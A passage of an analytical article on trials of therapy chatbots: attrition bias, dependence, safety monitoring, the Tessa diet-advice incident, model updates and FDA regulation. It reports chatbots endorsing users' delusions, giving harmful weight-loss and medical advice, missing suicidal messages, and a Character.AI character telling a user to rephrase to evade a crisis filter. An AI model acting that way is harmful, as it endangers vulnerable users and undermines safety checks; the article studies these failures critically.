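| Fido | Rule-based | Active | 18% | 15% |
| XiaoE | Reviewers disagree | Active | 10% | 35% |
| XiaoNan | Reviewers disagree | Active | 20% | 29% |
| Hong Kong chatbots | Rule-based | Waitlist | 16% | 9% |
| Minder | Rule-based | Waitlist or no treatment | 20% | 17% |
| MISHA | Rule-based | Waitlist or no treatment | 40% | 20% |
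| Therabot | Generative | Waitlist | 3% (both groups together) | 3% (both groups together) |
| Douyin companion | Generative | Waitlist | 37% | 11% |
| ChatMind | Generative | Questionnaires only | 36% or 66% | 35% or 44% |
| ChatGPT | Generative | Questionnaires only | 40% or 47% | 35% or 44% |

(ChatMind and ChatGPT have two figures because the paper's text and table disagree. The Douyin figure includes people whom the researchers shut out of the questionnaires for chatting too little.)

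Whether a chatbot is generative or rule-based explains little about how many people drop out. Generative chatbots have both the lowest attrition in the table and possibly the highest. The type of control group seems to matter more. In three of the four trials with an active control, the chatbot group lost fewer people than the control group. In every trial where the control group got nothing and there are separate figures for each group, the chatbot group lost more.

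Jabir and colleagues found a similar pattern in short trials. The odds of dropping out were 1.52 times as high with a chatbot as on a waitlist, but about the same with a chatbot as with an active control (0.96). People on a waitlist have no program to get tired of, and they often have to stay in the trial to get the chatbot at the end. The paper calls 1.52 and 0.96 log odds ratios but treats 1 as no difference, so they must be ordinary odds ratios.

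The table omits Emohaa because the available count understates its attrition. The review counts 70 of 90 chatbot users as analyzed, which would suggest 22% attrition, but those 70 include people whose missing final scores were replaced with their starting scores.

The few trials that compared chatbots directly also found no consistent advantage for the less structured design. People using the rule-based version of Woebot had slightly more sessions than those using the generative version, but more people finished their sessions with ordinary ChatGPT than with the more structured ChatMind.

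### How unequal dropout creates a benefit

In an invented trial of a chatbot that has no effect, 100 people are assigned to the chatbot and 100 to a waitlist. In each group, 50 people would improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9 anyway and 50 wouldn't improve at all. Five of the improvers leave each group for unrelated reasons. Among those who don't improve, 25 give up on the chatbot, but only five leave the waitlist.

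| | Chatbot | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Improvers who stay | 45 | 45 |
| Others who stay | 25 | 45 |
| Attrition | 30% | 10% |
| Average improvement, everyone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Average improvement, completers only | 3.9 points | 3.0 points |

Analyzing only the completers makes the useless chatbot appear to have a benefit of 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 5, that is an effect size of 0.17, about as large as many real estimates for chatbots. If the researchers count everyone who left as having no improvement, both groups improve by an average of 2.7 points and the false benefit disappears. That correction works here only because most of the people who left really hadn't improved.

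Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same number of people. If the waitlist also lost 30 people, 15 who improved and 15 who didn't, its completers would still average 3.0 points and the chatbot would look just as good.

The same bias could hide the benefits of a generative chatbot. Suppose the waitlist group in the example instead had a generative chatbot so pleasant that people kept using it even when it didn't help, while the other group had a frustrating rule-based one. The rule-based chatbot would then seem better by 0.9 points, only because the people it didn't help had dropped out.

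Of the 29 trials in the review by Gong and colleagues, 16 analyzed only the participants who finished. In a more extreme case, an older pilot trial by Suganuma and colleagues, about 88% of the control group and 24% of the chatbot group dropped out, according to *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a 2019 review. The trial's researchers then excluded 236 of the 427 remaining chatbot users for using the program on fewer than 15 days. They therefore compared the most persistent third of the chatbot users with about an eighth of the control group.

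### Does more use bring more benefit?

Gong and colleagues write that higher use generally goes with better outcomes, and therefore call increasing engagement critical. But as with Limbic's guided sessions, the heaviest users may differ from other users from the start. For example, they may have more free time or be less depressed, since depression makes it hard to keep up any routine.

Improvement can also affect how long people use a chatbot. Someone who starts to feel better may find the energy to continue, while someone who recovers by day ten may delete the app and be recorded as a dropout even though the chatbot worked. Random assignment avoids both problems, and in the Limbic trial the extra use that resulted from it brought no extra relief.

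Long use may even be a warning sign. A man with health anxiety might ask a chatbot ten times a day whether his headache could be a tumor. Each answer would calm him for an hour, but the reassurance would keep the worry going, so a CBT therapist would try to help him ask less often. His frequent use would still score highly on the usual engagement measures.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

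OpenAI and MIT ran the best-known trial on this question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

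People who talked longer each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't randomize how long people talked; participants chose for themselves, and their average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. A breakup in week two could make someone both lonelier and more talkative, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for that.

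The randomized comparisons are less alarming. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The difference in dependence was at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale. These results may be biased because they adjust for how long people used the chatbot, and voice itself made people talk longer. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but there was no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the drop.

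*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting with the companion app Replika to playing word games, each done daily for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, but 183 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants were also told not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations shallow.

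In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of the LLM Llama 3.1 to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics.

At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, though, people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the chatbot 3 points more. Emotional topics also increased reliance, by 7 points compared with politics in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health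 from four weeks of use.

So people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less and without getting better. This is a good reason not to treat wanting to return to a therapy chatbot as evidence that it works. But the effects were modest, and the chatbot wasn't delivering therapy. Some reliance may be harmless, or even useful if it helps someone finish a course of exercises.

(Attrition was again a poor guide to use. In this trial, with its 21 sessions, 89% of people finished, compared with 87% in a separate trial that required only one conversation and a later survey.)

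The most direct evidence comes from a trial that took chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomized 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants on their computers. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (P = .03). That group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Mood and general well-being didn't improve significantly more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group.

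An advantage of this trial is that it chose at random who stopped using AI, but the effect on loneliness was small. People who had used AI for longer each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that heavy use is the problem. People who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group were missing, so unequal dropout may have affected that figure.

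Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial is only indirect evidence about therapy chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot a question instead of a colleague may end up a little lonelier, but a chatbot that helps a depressed person plan a visit to a friend could make that person less lonely.

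## Do generative chatbots cause more harm?

The trials so far can't show whether generative chatbots cause more harm than rule-based ones. Most didn't measure harm systematically, and those that did were too small to detect rare harms. But the two designs fail in different ways, so their risks probably differ too.

### Misreading and improvising

A man might tell a chatbot that he has stopped taking his pills and finally sees what his neighbors are up to. A rule-based chatbot might classify this as "relationship problems" and offer an exercise on getting along with others. A generative chatbot would probably respond to what he said about the pills and the neighbors. It might urge him to call his doctor, but it might also tell him that plenty of people manage without medication, or ask what he thinks the neighbors are planning.

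When a rule-based chatbot misreads a user, it usually does harm by omission, such as by offering a harmless exercise without the warning the user needed. An LLM can omit the warning too, but it can also add something dangerous that no writer approved. In Dartmouth's announcement, Heinz said of Therabot that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

Wrong medical advice is mainly a risk of generative chatbots, since clinicians can remove it from a rule-based chatbot's script before release. Therabot's staff had to correct replies that gave medical advice, and *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes another chatbot that cited articles that don't exist.

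LLMs are also more likely to agree with false or dangerous beliefs, because they tend to agree with their users. A script can endorse such a belief by accident, as Woebot did in 2018, but it can't develop the idea. An LLM can supply supporting details, so the man could spend a week working out the neighbors' plan with one.

Either design can miss a crisis, because both often depend on separate software to recognize one. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 with only a prompt to control it, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. For a 2025 CrisisTalk article, *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn sent several products a message about feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". ChatGPT and Claude gave crisis lines and asked a follow-up question. Character.AI,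 an app for chatting with invented characters, showed no crisis message, apparently because its filter looked for particular words such as "suicide". One of its characters advised Hepburn to get around the filter by rephrasing. These were single tries on products that have since changed, but they show that a generative chatbot can have a crude rule-based crisis check.

Therabot's crisis classifier also raised false alarms, sometimes flagging people who talked about death without intending to act. Therabot kept the conversation going after every alert, even if the user ignored calls from staff, because Jacobson thought cutting people off could do serious harm.

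Any of these faults could lead to worsening symptoms or self-harm. So could a chatbot that simply doesn't help, if someone relies on it instead of getting treatment. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* lists turning to a chatbot instead of a professional in a crisis among the risks of generative AI. People seem more likely to do this with a fluent chatbot than with one that keeps misunderstanding them, because they soon give up on the latter.

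### What the trials recorded

Sohn and colleagues reviewed 39 trials, most of which tested rule-based chatbots. Of the 39, 23 had no systematic safety data. The chatbots' developers may have thought that reviewing the script in advance was enough.

Studies of generative chatbots have done no better. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers 21 of them, from 11 countries. Only two, the trials of Therabot and of the generative Woebot, had a formal process for monitoring adverse events. Most of the others had nobody checking conversations while people were using the chatbot, and several told users only in general terms to seek help in an emergency. The same reviewers' companion paper, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reports that use commonly declined over time, partly because inaccurate or ill-fitting replies had eroded people's trust. (From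 a safety point of view, losing trust in an inaccurate chatbot may be no bad thing.)

None of the 21 studies defined what would count as an adverse event, which has led to conflicting accounts of the Therabot trial. The safety review counts Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, which reports a pilot study of a supervised chatbot, says that the trial had no adverse events. Both descriptions are defensible, since bad advice that staff corrected in time may have injured nobody, but the second leaves out the 28 times that staff stepped in.

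The main trials with usable safety information compare as follows.

| Trial | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot for substance use (rule-based) | 88 people; no serious events related to the trial | 92 on a waitlist; no serious events related to the trial |
| Woebot (generative against rule-based) | 81 with the generative version; no serious or app-related events; 20 sent a message flagged as concerning | 79 with the rule-based version; no serious or app-related events; 13 sent a flagged message |
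| Therabot (generative) | 106 people; 15 staff contacts over safety concerns; 13 corrected replies | 104 on a waitlist; no conversations for staff to check |
| Limbic Care (generative) | 322 people; 37% had at least one event; none serious | 209 with a workbook; 38% had at least one event; none serious |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT (generative) | 44 and 60 people; no events reported | 43 without a chatbot; no events reported |

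The "No events reported" entry is the weakest. Kuta and colleagues list four questionnaires on symptoms and well-being and a question about attitudes to AI, but no question about harm. Someone who felt worse after talking to ChatMind would have had to report it unprompted. For the people using ordinary ChatGPT, the researchers relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards.

The Limbic Care figures are the best for comparing two groups, because McFadyen and colleagues asked everyone the same safety questions every week. With groups of this size, the true rate of health problems with the app could be from about 10 percentage points lower than with the workbook to 7 points higher. The count covered health problems of any kind, so a small increase in serious ones would not be visible in it.

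The table doesn't include deterioration rates, the share of people in each group whose symptoms became clearly worse. These rates would be useful because an average can hide deterioration. If 85 of 100 users improve by 4 points on the PHQ-9 and the other 15 get worse by 6, the group still improves by 2.5 points on average, which is close to the result for Limbic Care. Any trial that gave the PHQ-9 before and after treatment already has the data to calculate the deterioration rate among people who stayed in the trial.

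### Reading transcripts finds more problems

Therabot looks like the most dangerous chatbot in the table, most likely because staff read what it wrote. Suppose two chatbots each send 20 bad replies during a trial. One research team reads every conversation and finds 18 of the bad replies, while the other waits for complaints and gets two. The first chatbot then appears nine times worse, only because its team checked more carefully.

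Complaints are an especially poor way to find wrong advice, because a user who is told something false but convincing about medication has no reason to complain.

The comparison of the two Woebots has a similar flaw. Campellone and colleagues found the four odd generated replies because they had staff read every one, but they didn't have staff review the rule-based group's replies this way. The rule-based version misdescribed users' problems 80 times, and any of those mistakes might have upset someone.

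Waitlists make the imbalance worse. The plan for a trial of face-to-face treatment, *Evaluating 20-session augmented depression therapy for complex depression (ADepT+) versus usual care*, predicts more reported adverse events in the therapy group because people in it will have more contact with staff. Therabot's waitlist may have had just as many people with suicidal thoughts as the chatbot group, but nobody could have noticed them.

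Adverse event rates also depend heavily on what participants are asked. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults*, a review of online programs for people with chronic physical conditions, found nine trials with no adverse events and rates of 2% to 11% in others. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial of self-help for social anxiety, recorded every fever and cold, which makes for a high rate. Limbic's 37% therefore doesn't mean its app is several times as dangerous as the programs in the review.

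Trials of other online programs have used a better procedure. In *Self-Guided Internet-Based Mindfulness-Informed Stress Management for Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, researchers asked about negative experiences at every scheduled assessment, and a psychiatrist judged whether the program was likely to have caused each one. They counted an event as serious if someone got so much worse that they needed emergency care or a hospital stay. Chatbot researchers could do the same and also have blinded raters read transcripts from both groups.

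Differences in how hard studies looked for harm also weaken one of the safety review's main conclusions, that chatbots with several kinds of safeguard consistently did better than those that relied mostly on prompts. The conclusion is plausible, and HopeBot's prompt did fail, but that failure is on record because someone tested the chatbot with suicidal messages. Only two of the 21 studies had formal monitoring, so a lack of recorded failures is often weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

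In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health Voice and Chatbot*, researchers reviewed transcripts twice a week but didn't measure how many risky messages the automatic detection missed or how many of its alarms were false.

### What zero events can rule out

The generative Woebot had 81 users and no serious adverse events. To see how dangerous it could still be, call the true risk for each user *p*. The chance that all 81 escape harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 81 times. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce such luck only 5% of the time:

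(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%

This shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of people, works whenever a reasonably large group has no events. A risk of 3.7% would be far too high for a public app, but the trial can't rule it out. It also can't rule out a similar risk for the rule-based version, which had 79 users and no events.

Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes far more people:

Users needed without an event = 3 / 0.001 = 3,000

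The eight generative trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed had about 1,550 participants altogether, including the control groups. Even if all of them had used a chatbot and none had come to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 500. But only some of them used a chatbot, and many were in trials that didn't monitor harm.

Comparing the two designs is even harder. Suppose a rule-based chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000 and a generative one harms 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, far more than any chatbot trial has had.

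These trials are too small and too short to show whether chatbots affect suicide rates. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports more than 720,000 suicides worldwide each year, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, an eight-week trial with 1,000 participants would have 0.014 deaths on average, or about one death in 70 such trials. The risk is higher among depressed people, but trials usually exclude those at highest risk.

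Simulated conversations can partly fill this gap, because a developer can send a chatbot thousands of invented suicidal messages without endangering anyone. These tests show how often the chatbot answers badly, but not how often a bad answer leads a person to hurt themselves.

### Trial participants and the public

Five of the 21 generative studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. According to the safety review, the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis, and the Emohaa trial excluded anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The Limbic Care trial excluded anyone who was at risk of harming themselves or others, drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, or had a recent change in psychiatric medication. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found 36 studies in which clients used an LLM. Of these, 35 recruited people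 without a diagnosed mental disorder, and half had 42 participants or fewer.

These exclusions are reasonable, since nobody should test an unproven chatbot on people in acute danger without a very good reason. But they can remove the people the chatbot would harm. Suppose 2% of the public are prone to psychosis, and a chatbot seriously harms one in ten of them and nobody else. A trial that screens them all out will find no harm, however many people it enrolls. Among 100,000 users from the general public, the same chatbot would seriously harm 200.

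People with serious problems do use chatbots outside trials. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic, all with at least one diagnosed disorder. About 30% had consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot during a crisis, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful.

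That result is worrying, but it doesn't measure harm. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, and an unhelpful chatbot may have left them no worse off. The survey also missed people who never went to the clinic because a chatbot had helped them so much or had discouraged them from seeking treatment.

Staff also monitor trial participants. Monitoring raises the number of problems recorded but probably lowers the number that become serious, because staff can phone someone who seems to be in danger. The safety review considers it unrealistic for staff to read every conversation in a public product, and suggests software that picks out risky ones for human review. In a small pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of those participants needed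 a call. At the same rate, an app with a million users would have alerts for 80,000 people, which could take a lot of staff to review.

Some trials control use even more tightly. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* let participants reach the chatbot only during scheduled sessions. This makes the comparison with a therapist fairer, but it prevents the long late-night conversations that seem most likely to go wrong.

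Short trials may also end before some harms appear. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without any single reply that looks unsafe. A two-week trial of Woebot's short exercises would be unlikely to reveal this, and checking replies one by one could miss it even in a longer trial.

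### Cases from public use

The most alarming evidence comes from general-purpose and companion chatbots. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed press reports of people who became suicidal, delusional or paranoid after using one. In at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide, relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that the review covered 36 cases, most often involving ChatGPT or Character.AI, and that severe outcomes were especially common among adolescents. Many of these people had used the chatbot for hours a day. In one case, a lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged the suicide of a 14-year-old.

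These were not the therapy chatbots that researchers have tested. Kuta and colleagues did test ChatGPT, but the 60 people in that group were adults who had agreed to three conversations a week. A product that lets a teenager talk to a fictional romantic partner all night poses different risks from an app that leads an adult through a CBT exercise.

Case reports also don't show how often chatbots cause harm. If a chatbot had 100 million regular users and no effect on any of them, about 9,000 would still die by suicide each year at the worldwide average rate. Some of them would have discussed their plans with it. Journalists could therefore find transcripts of such conversations whether the chatbot caused deaths, prevented them or did neither. They would also miss most cases in which the family never looked at the phone.

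The cases are still useful because they show how harm could happen. A transcript in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion night after night is good evidence that chatbots can do this, and researchers can use it to decide what to look for in a trial.

### People without treatment also come to harm

Defenders of generative chatbots can point out that depression is dangerous without any chatbot. In one trial covered by *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression*, nine people who received therapy from trained lay workers and ten people in the control group had serious adverse events, such as unplanned hospital admissions. That was about 4% of each group.

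Treatment may prevent some deterioration. Three months into the trial of self-help for social anxiety, the share of people who had got worse was 10.9 percentage points lower with a self-help book than on the waitlist, and 9.4 points lower with a digital program. Both confidence intervals just included zero, so the benefit is uncertain, and neither treatment was a chatbot. But if a chatbot had a similar effect, withholding it would also harm people, and the news wouldn't report their cases because no one could identify them.

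This is a strong argument against demanding that a chatbot never harm anyone, especially where the alternative is no treatment. It is a much weaker argument for choosing a generative chatbot over a rule-based one. Suppose each design saves 5 people in 1,000 from getting seriously worse, but the generative one seriously harms 2 in 1,000 and the rule-based one seriously harms 1. Both would be better than no treatment, but the rule-based one would be the better choice.

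## Does a trial result still hold after the chatbot is changed?

A trial tests the version of a chatbot that its participants used. Developers often change the software afterwards but keep the name, which makes it unclear how much of the result still applies. The best-known example is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. A rule-based version did well in a randomized trial. In 2023, after an upgrade, Tessa gave users weight-loss advice, and the charity offering the chatbot took it down.

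### Tessa in the trial

Tessa's program condensed an older online CBT course into eight conversations of about ten minutes each. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helped pay for it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University who helped lead the team, said its members thought AI wasn't ready for people at risk of eating disorders, so they wrote every reply in advance. "By design, it couldn't go off the rails," she said in an NPR broadcast carried by Peoria Public Radio (2023). *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team refined the script. Nicholas Jacobson, who also leads the work on Therabot, co-wrote the paper.

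The trial of Tessa, published by Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues in 2022, enrolled 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa reduced their concerns about weight and shape and showed some potential for preventing eating disorders, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper on a similar chatbot. If half of the women got Tessa, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.21 standard deviations, which few chatbot trials can match. But the result applied only to the version tested, which consisted of about 80 minutes of fixed text.

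### Tessa in 2023

In late May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that the chatbot Tessa had told her how to lose weight. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried it and got some of the same advice. In screenshots quoted by Global News, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. Tessa also suggested weighing oneself weekly and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

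*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's complaint, then deleted its statement when evidence supported her. On May 30, NEDA said it had taken the program down until further notice.

Counting calories and weighing oneself can be part of an eating disorder, and Maxwell said that everything Tessa suggested had led to hers. The same advice would be unremarkable in a leaflet for people with obesity, and Tessa also warned against losing weight too fast and suggested seeing a professional.

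According to Gizmodo, about 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and outsiders couldn't tell how many got such replies. So the rate of these replies can't be compared with the trial, and there is no count of people who were harmed.

### Who changed Tessa, and who knew?

Cass, formerly X2AI, ran Tessa and also made Tess. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that Cass had changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's version of the story (2023), the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. If so, the feature had been running for at least five months before Maxwell complained.

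NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had made the change without the charity's knowledge or approval (WYSU, 2023). Rauws said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both could be right, since a contract can allow upgrades without the charity knowing about each one. Both organizations apologized.

NEDA's public defense of Tessa fits Thompson's account. During the scandal, the charity insisted that Tessa wasn't AI, and Thompson cited the trial with 700 women. That would have been a strange defense from someone who knew Tessa could now compose its own answers, because the trial had tested a program that couldn't.

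The generative feature may not have written all the bad advice. Ostroff, a critic, separately objected to a reply that recommended replacing a bag of chips with a healthier snack. Rauws said this reply was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it and it wasn't part of the program they designed. If both are right, someone outside her team added it to the script.

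Maxwell and Conason also got the same wording about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss. Stored text would produce this kind of repetition, but LLMs repeat stock phrases too. Only Cass's records could show which part of the software produced the diet advice.

Tessa is therefore evidence that a trial's results can't be assumed to hold for software its participants never used, and that even the organization offering a chatbot may not know when it has changed. It is much weaker evidence that generative chatbots are more dangerous than rule-based ones.

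### What can change

When someone edits a rule-based chatbot's script, a clinician can read the new lines, and the rest stays as tested. In a generative chatbot, a new model or a reworded prompt can affect any reply, including replies to messages that nobody tested. A change to a filter can let through text that the old one would have blocked.

Some of these changes are outside the developer's control. The generative version of Woebot ran on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, about two months after the last participant finished. When the results appeared in 2025, Woebot Health could no longer offer the version it had tested.

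The models in the other main trials with a known model are also old:

| Chatbot in the trial | Model | Year of release | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emohaa | EVA2.0 | 2022 | Over 4 years |
| Woebot, generative version | text-davinci-003 | 2022 | 4 years |
| Therabot | Falcon and Llama 2, judging by the paper's references | 2023 | Over 3 years |
| ChatGPT, in the ChatMind trial | Mostly GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.5 years |

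Developers have released several generations of stronger models since these trials. None of the trials tested a chatbot comparable to today's leading ones.

A developer can avoid forced changes by running an openly available model on its own computers. Dartmouth could in principle keep the tested version of Therabot for decades, but patients would then be using a 2023 model when much better ones exist. That is hard to justify if the newer models are also better for patients.

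### Better, or wrong in new ways?

Newer models will probably do better. Emohaa's generative chatbot often failed to retain what users had told it, a problem that current models largely avoid. Some design features also seem to keep their benefit when the model changes. Limbic's software layer raised clinicians' ratings of four different LLMs by about the same amount.

A prompt that works well with one model may not work as well with another. In K-Bench, the same therapy prompt lowered the scores of more model setups than it raised. A team could spend months adjusting a prompt with clinicians, move it to a newer model and get worse replies than that model would have given without it.

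Improving the model can also create new risks. People who would stop using a stilted chatbot after ten minutes might talk to its successor for hours and trust it more when it is wrong. At a November 2025 meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker named two relevant weaknesses of LLMs: they tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and they can be confident about questions that have no answer.

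Neither side of this argument can do without new tests, and the tests for rare bad replies have to be large. Therabot's staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Suppose an update doubled that rate to one in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a developer would need this many replies from each version:

Replies per version = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.0005 + 0.001) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

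Repeating the Therabot trial wouldn't produce the 47,000 replies needed, because its users sent only about 26,000 messages. Simulated users could generate that many replies quickly, though a person or a program would have to judge them all. Simulated users can't get better or worse, so researchers would need real patients to find out whether the updated chatbot still relieved depression. A trial to show that the new version is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse than the old one takes nearly 800 people, and the model might be out of date before the trial ended.

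### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA regulates software intended to treat a disease. It asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical LLM chatbot at the committee's November 2025 meeting. Doctors would prescribe the chatbot to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), written to prepare the committee, notes that people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. Such trials therefore typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in every respect, including how long people use it, except the therapeutic element. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee agreed waitlists "may not be ideal controls".

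Committee members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure everyday functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. They asked how often a device misses safety problems, and they wanted testing to start under a clinician's supervision. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records these requests.

The committee set no minimum follow-up period, but for nonprescription versions it called for high-quality trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time". It considered a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions on its own the riskiest, and members were strongly uncomfortable with nonprescription use by children and adolescents.

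None of the main generative trials would meet these standards. The Therabot trial used a waitlist as its control and lasted eight weeks. The Limbic Care trial had a good active control, but the company ran it, excluded people at risk of harming themselves and stopped at six weeks. The committee's advice is sensible, but it doesn't bind the FDA.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a procedure that could cover some updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA can approve them along with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each one. For generative AI, the FDA says it would look at how specific the plan is, what limits apply to automatic updates, how the manufacturer will track performance, and how users will learn about changes.

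If Tessa had been a regulated device with such a plan, Cass would have had to include the question-and-answer feature in it or apply separately. Either way, someone outside the company would have known about the feature. The procedure works less well when a supplier replaces the underlying model, because a chatbot company can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The company could only promise to run certain tests before switching.

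Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should run those tests. Jacobson argued that models change so fast that developers must evaluate them continuously themselves, while the FDA audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that before the FDA authorizes a device, it should examine the risk that the device's behavior will change. He feared the agency would otherwise look for problems only after approval. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, thought evaluating constantly changing systems was almost impossible with the FDA's resources.

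Jacobson is probably right that the FDA can't retest every version of every chatbot. But his proposal depends on developers noticing and reporting problems, and Cass had apparently run its new feature for months before an activist found the diet tips. Two speakers from MIT suggested also requiring companies to give independent researchers a way to send test messages to their chatbots, so that the researchers could try the same simulated crises on each new version. That could catch dangerous replies, but it couldn't show whether a new version helped users less.

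Committee members also wanted companies to keep watching for declining performance and overuse after release. Several thought a chatbot's label should name its underlying model. That would be an easy way for doctors to check whether the version they prescribe is the one tested in the trial.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not authorized any generative chatbot for mental health. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI, none of them generative. Moen (2026) reaches the same conclusion about mental health from the FDA's own list, in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from a company that sells a mental health app. Moen adds that the digital treatments the FDA has authorized are narrow prescription products without conversational AI, such as one for schizophrenia cleared in July 2026.

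On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices (FDA, 2026). The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. Patients, health care providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

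The paper suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who formerly directed a division of the National Institute of Mental Health, had made a similar suggestion at the committee meeting. When clinics hire a therapist, they check the therapist's qualifications rather than repeat the trials of CBT. Similarly, a new model that can pass the same exam as the old one might not need its own trial.

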